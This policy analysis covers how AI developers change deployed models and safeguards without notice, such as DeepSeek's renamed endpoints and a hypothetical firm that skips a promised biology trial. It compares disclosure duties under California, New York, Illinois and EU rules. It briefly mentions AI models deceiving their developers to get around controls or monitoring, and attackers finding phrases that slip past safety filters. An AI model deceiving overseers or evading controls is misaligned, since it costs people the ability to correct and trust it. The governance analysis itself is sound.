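On 29 September 2025, DeepSeek pointed both of its standard API names, including deepseek-chat, at V3.2-Exp. A company that had tested deepseek-chat early that month and launched a product in October would have launched with a model two versions newer than the one it tested, without changing any code. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did not cover V3.2-Exp either. It reported tests of V3.1 and two versions of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model.

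TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI had run the models on its own computers. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone can still run exactly what CAISI tested. The results were therefore still useful, but they no longer described what customers got by requesting "deepseek-chat".

DeepSeek logged each of these changes with its date and the name of the new model. Abraham and Bucknall use deepseek-chat to show that a model can change while its name stays the same, which is a different problem from secrecy. The log's entries for these models often give scores for mathematics, coding or reasoning, but none gives a result for dangerous capabilities or for refusing harmful requests.

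DeepSeek has continued the practice under new names. On 31 July 2026 it replaced the preview behind deepseek-v4-flash with a version that had the same architecture and new post-training. Tencent Cloud postponed the upgrade, so the same name led to different models at the two companies. In September DeepSeek redirected the name again, to a model with a new architecture. It also replaced the version behind V4 Pro in August, after CAISI had tested that model in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, noticed the new version on 12 August but couldn't find an obvious announcement page. DeepSeek's log entry is dated 13 August.

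### What a content hash can show

Fixed names prevent this kind of confusion if customers use them and the provider keeps its promise. A content hash makes that promise more precise. It is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each version of a model by a hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash with the results, and a customer can later request the same version.

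Abraham and Bucknall argue that an evaluator can use the hash to verify that the served model is identical to the tested one. This is slightly overstated, because the evaluator can't see which file Replicate's server has loaded and has to trust the hash it reports. The hash still helps, since a company that swapped the file but kept the old hash would be making a plainly false statement. If the company identified the model only by a name like "GPT-5", it could say that the name had always covered several versions.

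A hash also covers only what goes into it.

| Change after the evaluation | Would a hash of the weights reveal it? |
|---|---|
| New weights behind the same name | Yes |
| Lower numerical precision | Yes, if the hash covers the file actually in use |
| New system prompt | No |
| Looser safety classifier | No |
| Different routing between models | No |
| Smaller or larger computing budget | No |

Larkfield's relaxed filter would therefore go unnoticed. Anthropic's fixed model names have a similar limit. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights and configuration behind a name won't change, but that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can. It warns that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour, but doesn't give customers a list of them.

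A developer could also publish hashes of its system prompt and classifiers without revealing their contents. Outsiders would then learn that something had changed, but not whether staff had corrected a typo or removed a safeguard. Finding that out would require inspecting both versions, which an external assessor could do in confidence. Hashes would be of little use for a router that learns continuously, because its hash would keep changing. Repeating the evaluation on the whole system every month would reveal more.

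### Testing from outside

Outsiders can also look for changes by sending a system the same prompts at regular intervals. Suppose they use 500 dangerous requests and the system refuses 98%, which leaves ten failures. If the refusal rate falls to 95%, they should see about 25 failures, too many to put down to chance. If it falls to 97.5%, they should see twelve or thirteen, which they couldn't distinguish from chance variation. The test also wouldn't show which part of the system had changed, such as the weights, the system prompt or a filter.

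Contracts may discourage even this. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, but only Cohere does so explicitly. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) prohibit using their services to compete with them, which the researchers think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. A university that measures refusal rates isn't building a rival model, so "six of nine" probably overstates how many providers forbid independent tests, though the terms of all six may still deter a cautious university.

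Citing press reports, Abraham and Bucknall write that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and that benchmarking was among the concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat academics. The researchers propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider. Providers that are open in other respects don't always welcome outside tests. Cohere has the highest percentage score of the nine, after an adjustment for questions that don't apply to it, but also the most explicit ban.

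### Reasons to change a system quietly

The best argument for quiet changes is that safeguards come under attack. If people discover a phrase that gets past a biology filter, the developer may be able to block it within an hour. Repeating every evaluation first would leave the gap open for days, and publishing the details would help attackers find similar gaps elsewhere. Speed can matter for ordinary faults too. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, it also changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. OpenAI describes prompts as easy to modify, although they affect a model's answers less than further training does.

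This is a good reason to act first and withhold some details, but not to stay silent afterwards. A notice that the developer tightened a biology filter on 3 March, followed two weeks later by new test results, would give an attacker almost no useful information. The argument is also weaker when a developer loosens a safeguard, since that is seldom an emergency, though it can be if a filter suddenly disrupts a hospital's software. Announcing a looser filter might attract attackers, but they can also discover the change by testing the filter themselves.

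Developers can also object that they make too many small changes to announce each one, and that details of routing or computing budgets would reveal their costs to competitors. The number of changes is a real difficulty, because a list of 300 trivial adjustments could hide the one that matters. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for which changes should trigger disclosure or new tests, and they expect companies to resist because of the cost, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection, since a developer can report a router change and its effect on safety scores without explaining how the router works.

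None of the nine providers appears to have responded publicly to the study. Some of their practices have moved toward its recommendations, though OpenAI's changes began before the study. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists separate reports for updates that don't change a model's name, including one for GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October 2026. The system card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated change log, in which OpenAI disclosed that it had corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because of a misconfiguration.

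In November DeepSeek gave API customers an optional safety check that reviews requests and answers and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. The company advises anyone who offers a service to the public to turn the check on. Two products can therefore use deepseek-flash, one with the check and one without, so anyone reporting a safety score for "deepseek-flash" would need to state whether the check was on.

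## What must be reported by law, and to whom?

Larkfield relaxed its biology filter without changing its framework, model or system card. Whether it had to report this to anyone depends on where it does business and which changes the local rules cover. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety frameworks of the largest AI developers. The EU's AI Act imposes its own duties, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Under all of these rules, a developer has to tell somebody when it rewrites its framework, but generally not when it ignores the framework without changing it.

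### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

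The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A developer could therefore drop a test for sycophancy, like the ones OpenAI promised after withdrawing its GPT-4o update, without affecting its duties under SB 53.

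The central duty, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is for a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or name any test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this "a very light-touch approach" and noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards. What a developer must do to comply therefore depends on what it has promised. California law requires Larkfield to hold an expert trial on every new model because Larkfield promised to, but would require only the automated test if Larkfield had promised nothing more.

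A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The California Legislature defined twelve terms in the act but didn't define "material modification". It also didn't require the developer to list what it changed, and Zhu's comparison of frameworks showed that a justification can leave out a lot.

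A second kind of disclosure is due when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. By then it must have published a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise four things:

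- the assessments of catastrophic risk it conducted under its framework
- their results
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements

All four items on the list concern things the developer did, so the list doesn't include an assessment that the developer promised but didn't conduct. The developer also has some control over when a report is due, because its framework must explain how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified.

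A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for a purpose other than mainly development or evaluation. OpenAI therefore did not have to produce a transparency report for GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided not to release it. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal models public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

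Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count. So even a very bad result on a safety evaluation is normally not a reportable incident.

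SB 53 also bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bars large developers from making such statements about following their own frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

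Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to comply with its own framework. The section mentions only large developers, so it sets no penalty for a smaller one that publishes no transparency report. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty. He can also sue under broader laws, and in November 2026 he sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

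Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million in response to opponents' objections. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have given an outsider a reason to check whether a company had run the tests it promised.

California returned to audits in September 2026 with two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws regulate who may carry out an audit. Neither requires a developer to have one, despite the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. From 2029, auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law must register, and they can apply for a higher, government-approved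 status. Some developers may choose to have an audit because it may help limit their legal liability. Governor Newsom also ordered a group of experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's existing AI safety laws, and raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier companies.

Official guidance has been slower to arrive. Gray and Noveroske, of the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, wrote in an undated note that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its reporting system and was offering contact details in the meantime. By 1 January 2027, the office must produce its first annual report, with anonymised and aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. By the same date, California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department does not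 have to review the term "material modification".

### New York and Illinois

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Most of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches SB 53 almost word for word, including the 30-day rule and the four summaries. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. They are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

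Some of the remaining differences make New York's law stricter. A developer must report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. That office must agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than every three months, whereas in California the developer just specifies one. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The act's rulemaking section might allow the office to clarify what counts as a material modification.

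Large developers in New York must also file a "disclosure statement" with the office, and renew it every two years or when the information in it materially changes. The statement gives the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but no safety information.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, often called SB 315, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have and follow a framework starts a year later. The 30-day rule and the transparency report have no separate start date, so it is unclear what they require in 2027 from a developer that doesn't yet need a framework under Illinois law. In practice, the largest developers already need one under California law.

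Illinois differs most from California and New York in requiring audits, which neither of those states does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has complied with the section on frameworks and reports, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies.

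The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and explain the reasons for each. The section requires compliance with the framework, so a skipped test can be a deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. The penalties are the same as New York's and also apply to a developer that does not get an audit.

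### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, falls into this category. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that don't sign the code must show compliance in another way.

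A signatory that updates its framework must add a changelog describing how and why it changed the text, with a version number and date. California requires only the reason for the change. The code also requires a changelog for every update, however minor. The signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to the new version within five business days of confirming it. The public may see much less, because a signatory has to publish a summary of its framework only "if and insofar as" that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

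A signatory must also give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model. It can send the report up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report and the office accepts that the signatory is acting in good faith. The report describes the evaluations and their results and explains why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable. If no independent external evaluator took part, the signatory must explain which exemption applied.

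The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Such grounds can include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer or evidence that the original evaluations were inaccurate. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and report before putting the changed version on the market. In other cases it has a reasonable time. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or the signatory is about to release a more capable one. Each updated report must include a changelog and reach the office within five business days.

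If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, the signatory doesn't have to use external evaluators, provide six-monthly updates or publish a summary of the model report. To qualify, the signatory must compare the new model with a reference model whose risks it knows well and has found acceptable. It must foresee no materially different route to harm, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher, and there must be no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. This is stricter than accepting an unsupported claim that a model is "not frontier", but the signatory makes the comparison itself. If it chooses benchmarks on which both models already get full marks, the scores can't show that the new model is more capable.

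The code differs from the American laws in two ways that affect skipped tests. First, it sets a minimum standard for evaluations, which must be at least state of the art and include a serious effort to elicit the model's abilities. A signatory can't avoid this standard by promising less in its framework. Second, it requires the signatory to assess its own adherence to the framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that adherence has been materially undermined. The assessment must record every instance of non-adherence since the previous assessment and the reasons for it. The five-day rule covers the framework and its updates but not this assessment, so the AI Office may have to ask for it.

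### Triggers and deadlines compared

| Trigger | Rules | Recipient | Deadline | Public? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material change to framework | California | Public, on developer's website | 30 days | Yes, may be redacted | $1 million per violation |
| Material change to framework | New York, Illinois | Public, on developer's website | 30 days | Yes, may be redacted | $1 million, then $3 million |
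| Any update to framework | EU code | AI Office | 5 business days after confirmation | Summary, if necessary | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New or substantially modified model | California | Public, on developer's website | By deployment | Yes, may be redacted | $1 million per violation |
| New or substantially modified model | New York, Illinois | Public, on developer's website | By deployment | Yes, may be redacted | $1 million, then $3 million |
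| New model | EU code | AI Office | By release, or 15 business days later with an interim report | Summary, if necessary | As above for the EU |
| Case for accepting a model's risk undermined | EU code | AI Office | Reasonable time; before release if the change is deliberate | Summary, if necessary | As above for the EU |
| Assessment of risk from internal use | California | Office of Emergency Services | Every 3 months, or developer's own schedule | No | $1 million per violation |
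| Assessment of risk from internal use | New York, Illinois | State office or agency | Every 3 months, or an agreed schedule | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Critical safety incident | California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if danger is imminent | Only in aggregate | $1 million per violation |
| Critical safety incident | New York, Illinois | State office or agency; in Illinois also the Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if danger is imminent | Only in aggregate | $1 million, then $3 million |
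| Serious incident | EU code | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No | As above for the EU |
| Annual audit, from 2028 | Illinois | Public, state agency and Attorney General | 30 days after developer receives it | Yes, may be redacted | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Promised test skipped, framework unchanged | California, New York | Nobody | None | No | As above for each state, for the breach itself |

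The EU fines are for breaking the AI Act, since the code is voluntary. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models.

### Could federal law override the states?

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. Alan Butler, who heads the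 Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act is the bill most likely to change the duties described here. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it in July 2026. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, report incidents and submit to independent review. Section 9(b) of the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office expected the frontier safety laws of all three states to be federalised.

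In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan announced that she would change this to "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal act does. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The full text of the new version wasn't public at the end of November. A floor would probably preserve the Illinois audit if the federal review turned out to be weaker, but someone would have to decide which of the two audit rules protects the public more.

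California and New York may let developers meet state incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois would also require the standard to include equivalent audits.

### Larkfield skips its trial

Suppose Larkfield counts as a large frontier developer and operates in all of these places. It has dropped the expert trial it promised and passed the automated test only on a rerun, with 58%. Its system card reads "Biology evaluations passed."

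**California.** Larkfield's framework hasn't changed, so it has no modification to publish. Its transparency report must summarise the assessments it conducted, so it must cover the automated test. The first run was arguably also an assessment with a result, and an honest summary would include it, though Larkfield could reply that a summary need not list every run. If the trial would have used outside biologists and no other outsiders took part, the report must show that no third party was involved, which might make a careful reader wonder why. If the biologists were employees, the report need not contain even that clue. There is no critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt.

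The sentence in the system card is Larkfield's biggest legal problem. It refers to "evaluations", and the framework promises two, so readers would naturally conclude that Larkfield ran both. The sentence may well be a misleading statement about compliance. Larkfield could have avoided this by writing "The model scored 58% on our automated biology test," which is true, although even this could mislead readers about which version was tested. The ban on false statements gives a developer that has skipped a test a reason to disclose less.

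Larkfield has still broken its duty to comply with its framework, and the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for that alone, but he would first have to learn of the violation. A reader could compare the framework with the card and ask what happened to the trial, or an employee could report it. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the law. It doesn't protect contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill, so an outside biologist whose trial Larkfield had cancelled could not rely on it.

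In New York, the result will be much the same from January 2027, with a higher maximum penalty if Larkfield repeats the violation. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so the state depends more on outsiders who read the documents closely.

**Illinois.** Suppose Larkfield releases the model in March 2028 and its auditor reports in December. If the auditor considers the missing trial a material deviation, it must describe and explain the deviation, and Larkfield must publish the redacted report by a deadline in January 2029. The public would learn about the missing trial roughly ten months after the release, unless the redactions hid it. An auditor that accepted the excuse could conclude that Larkfield had "substantially complied", but it would still have to record a material deviation.

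Illinois employees have a better chance of reporting it sooner. They can use the Attorney General's workplace hotline, and Larkfield must offer an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on any investigation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists such a channel in California's SB 53 too, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California's law.

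**The EU.** If Larkfield has signed the code, its model report must describe the evaluations it relied on and, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe, explain why no independent evaluator took part. The AI Office can compare the report with Larkfield's framework, which it already has. It could also object that one automated test on an older version of the model doesn't meet the code's standard, regardless of what Larkfield had promised. Within twelve months Larkfield must record that it skipped the trial and why, but it doesn't automatically have to send that record to anyone.

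The reporting duties are different for the relaxed filter, which blocks 80% of dangerous answers instead of 95%. Under the EU code, the change probably undermines Larkfield's case for accepting the risk and requires an updated model report. In California, it is unclear whether a looser filter makes a "substantially modified version" of the model, and this depends partly on how Larkfield's own framework defines one. Larkfield is in breach if it promised in the framework to block 95% of dangerous answers, but it may have no duty to tell anyone if it promised only "appropriate safeguards".

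### Changing a rule and departing from it

Larkfield could also have avoided the trial by deleting it from its framework. Suppose it did so on 1 March and released the model on 2 March. In California, it would then have until 31 March to publish the new framework and a justification, by which time people would have been using the model for four weeks. If it met that deadline, it would have broken no promise and would owe no penalty, even though the model would be as untested as if Larkfield had kept the rule and ignored it.

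| | Larkfield deletes the rule | Larkfield ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is it lawful in California? | Yes | No |
| Must Larkfield tell the public? | Yes, within 30 days | No |
| Who has to notice? | Anyone who reads the new text | Someone who knows that the trial never took place |

A developer with cautious lawyers will prefer to change the rule, which at least leaves a public record, but one that doubts anyone will check may prefer to ignore it. If the Attorney General has a one in ten chance of finding out, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $100,000, less than two hours' revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The damage to the developer's reputation could be much worse, but that also depends on someone finding out.

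One possible reading of SB 53 would narrow this gap. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and doesn't limit the term to the published document. If Larkfield's managers wrote an internal memo ending expert trials for all future models, the memo might count as a modification of those protocols, which Larkfield would have to publish within 30 days. This reading is much harder to defend for a single skipped trial, which breaks a protocol without replacing it, or for an unwritten decision.

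Many frameworks also contain exceptions, and a developer that relies on one neither breaches its framework nor triggers the duty to report. If Larkfield had promised trials "where feasible", it could decide that this one wasn't feasible and skip it without breaking its rules. It would then have neither modified nor violated its framework, and an Illinois auditor would have no deviation to describe unless the auditor disputed that judgement.

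Legislators may have had good reasons not to make developers report every departure from their frameworks. Frameworks run to dozens of pages, and a regulator notified of every minor lapse, such as a document finished two days late, would soon stop reading the notices. A developer that had to report every lapse might also write a vaguer framework with fewer commitments. Neither reason applies strongly to a capability evaluation that the developer promised to run before release and didn't. There can be only a few of these per model, and the developer is already writing a report about the other evaluations. California could cover them by adding a fifth item to the four summaries, listing any assessment that the framework required and the developer did not conduct, with the reason.

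## Which changes should count as a material relaxation?

A list of skipped assessments would show that Larkfield never held its expert trial, but not that it had changed its other promised test. Suppose Larkfield replaces the 200 questions in its automated biology test with 200 harder ones, and a model still passes if it answers fewer than 60% correctly. Its new model failed on the old questions with a score of 63% but passes on the new ones with 52%. Larkfield has still run an automated test with a 60% limit, as its framework promises, so the list would not include the change.

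Whether Larkfield has to report the swap depends on what counts as a material change, a term the state laws don't define. Researchers have proposed two definitions for AI, and US law has older ones for investments, nuclear reactors and medical devices. These definitions lead to different conclusions about the swap, mainly because some apply to what a developer promises, some to the product it sells and one to how it tests.

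### What the developer promises

Under Zhu's definition, which applies to the text of a framework, each of these edits by Larkfield would be material because it alters one of the six dimensions of a commitment:

| Dimension | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test every new model | Test every new flagship model |
| Threshold or trigger | Pass below 60% | Pass below 70% |
| Actor | Outside biologists run the trial | Larkfield's staff run the trial |
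| Strength of obligation | "We will hold a trial" | "We aim to hold a trial" |
| Disclosure | Publish the score | Publish whether the model passed |
| Consequence | No release after a fail | Management review after a fail |

Zhu ranks the strength of wording in four steps: "must" and "will", then "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Rewording a promise at the same strength is not material. Zhu rejected simpler definitions because counting every edit would mix changes of obligation with changes of style, and counting only the strength of the wording would miss most of the material changes in the frameworks.

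The six dimensions don't include method. Zhu puts commitments about how a developer runs its evaluations in their own category, but a change to one of them is material only if it also alters one of the six dimensions, such as scope. Larkfield's swap changes the framework's text only if the framework names the questions. Skipping the trial doesn't count either, because Zhu compares successive versions of a commitment, not a commitment with what the developer did. The definition is also harder to apply to a vaguely written framework.

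### What the developer sells

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for changes to a deployed system, each with its own duty:

- **Capability.** The change moves the system's benchmark scores by more than a set amount, significantly alters how often it refuses requests in a fixed set of safety tests, or gives it a dangerous ability it didn't have before. The developer must repeat the full evaluation.
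- **Drift.** The system's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount, for example in their meaning or in how reliably they follow a required format. The developer must update its documentation.
- **Component.** The developer changes a part of the system around the model, such as the system prompt, a safety classifier, the router, the tools or the computing budget. It must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

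The proposal describes its numerical thresholds as illustrative. The unit matters as much as the number. When Larkfield relaxed its biology filter, the share of dangerous requests that succeeded rose from 1% to 4%. A threshold of five percentage points would not cover this change, but a threshold set at a doubling of the success rate would.

The US rule on medical devices also applies to the product. Makers of many devices must file a notice called a 510(k) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. According to FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?*, a maker must file again for a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A software change may require a new filing if it introduces a risk of significant harm or alters a control that prevents such harm.

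The word "could" makes this rule stricter than it looks. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains that a maker has to file whenever its risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, even if the changed device then passes all its routine tests. Significant improvements count too. If AI developers had to follow the same rule, Larkfield could not skip reporting a new filter just because its safety scores had held up.

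FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) acknowledges that the agency and device makers sometimes interpret the rule's terms "major" and "significant" differently. The FDA first issued guidance on these terms in 1997 and replaced it twenty years later with longer documents containing flowcharts and examples. California's term "material modification" will probably need similar examples before companies can apply it consistently.

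Neither the three triggers nor the device rule covers Larkfield's swap, because the model and everything around it have not changed. The swap is a particular problem for the capability and drift triggers, which rely on fixed sets of tests. If Larkfield replaces those tests, it can no longer measure whether its system has changed. Abraham and Bucknall worry that developers will tune their systems to the fixed tests, and suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use unpublished ones. Rotation would help, but each new set might be less demanding than the last.

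### What a reasonable reader would want to know

US securities law treats a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important when making a decision. For events that may not happen, courts consider both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. The same test could apply to changes in AI safety evaluations, judged by what would matter to people deciding whether to buy, insure or regulate a model. It would cover changes of any kind, including rerunning an evaluation after a bad result, which changes neither the framework nor the product.

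The materiality test used for investors works less well when readers care about different outcomes. Investors mostly care about the value of their shares, whereas a hospital may care about medical errors and a biosecurity official about help with weapons. Weighing the likelihood of a harm against its size also gives little guidance on catastrophic risks. A tiny change in the chance of thousands of deaths could be material, so a cautious developer might report almost every change, while a careless one might call them all too speculative.

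Under the reasonable-reader definition, whether Larkfield's swap is material depends on what the company knows. Anyone who saw that the model had scored 63% on the old questions and 52% on the new ones would consider the swap important. But if Larkfield had never run the old questions on this model, it could honestly say it had no reason to think the swap mattered. Applying the definition takes evidence about the effect of a change, but the definition doesn't require the developer to collect any.

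### How the developer tests

The US nuclear rule directly addresses changes of method. A reactor's safety analysis report describes the plant and the evaluation methods the operator used to show it was safe, such as a calculation of how hot the fuel would get in an accident. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* (section 50.59 of the nuclear regulations) lets operators make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but requires prior approval for any change that would have one of eight listed effects.

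Seven of them concern the plant. An operator needs approval for a change that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents, the likelihood of malfunctions or the consequences of either. It also needs approval for changes that would make a new type of accident possible, let a malfunction have a new result, or alter or exceed a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material.

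The eighth is a departure from a method of evaluation, even if nothing in the plant changes. Without approval, the operator may change an element of its method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", or switch to another method if the NRC has already approved it for the intended use. Without this rule, an operator whose calculated temperature was too close to the limit could solve the problem by adopting a more lenient calculation.

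Larkfield's swap is similar. If the new questions count as an element of the same method, the result is neither conservative nor essentially the same, because the model's score fell by 11 points and a lower score makes the model look safer. If they count as a different method, Larkfield would need approval regardless of the results. Of the existing definitions, only the nuclear rule clearly covers the swap.

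The nuclear rule doesn't transfer perfectly to AI evaluations. A reactor calculation normally gives the same answer every time, and the NRC has examined the method. No regulator approved Larkfield's original questions, and in California no regulator could approve the new ones, so an AI version would have to require disclosure instead of permission. The nuclear rule also covers only methods that the operator has described. OpenAI's framework promises a suite of evaluations without naming them, so few changes would count as departures from it.

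Medical device regulators have also had to decide which changes to a clinical trial need approval. An earlier version of the trial rule, quoted in the FDA's guidance on changes during trials, required a sponsor to get approval before changing the trial plan in a way that might affect its "scientific soundness". The requirement applied even if the sponsor didn't know whether the change would make the device look better or worse. That standard is useful for AI evaluations too, because a developer usually decides to change a test before it has results from the new one.

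### Larkfield's changes under each definition

The table applies each definition to eight of Larkfield's changes. For the nuclear rule, it treats the evaluations in Larkfield's framework as approved methods. For the device rule, it treats the last system Larkfield fully evaluated as the cleared device.

| Change | Six dimensions | Three triggers | Reasonable reader | Nuclear rule | Device rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
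| Deletes the expert trial from its framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Skips the trial but keeps the promise | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swaps the questions and keeps the pass mark | No | No | If Larkfield knows the effect | Yes | No |
| Reruns a failed test and reports only the pass | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests a version from six weeks before the end of training | No | Perhaps | Yes | Probably | Perhaps |
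| Corrects a scoring script, which turns a fail into a pass | No | No | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Relaxes the filter from 95% to 80% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
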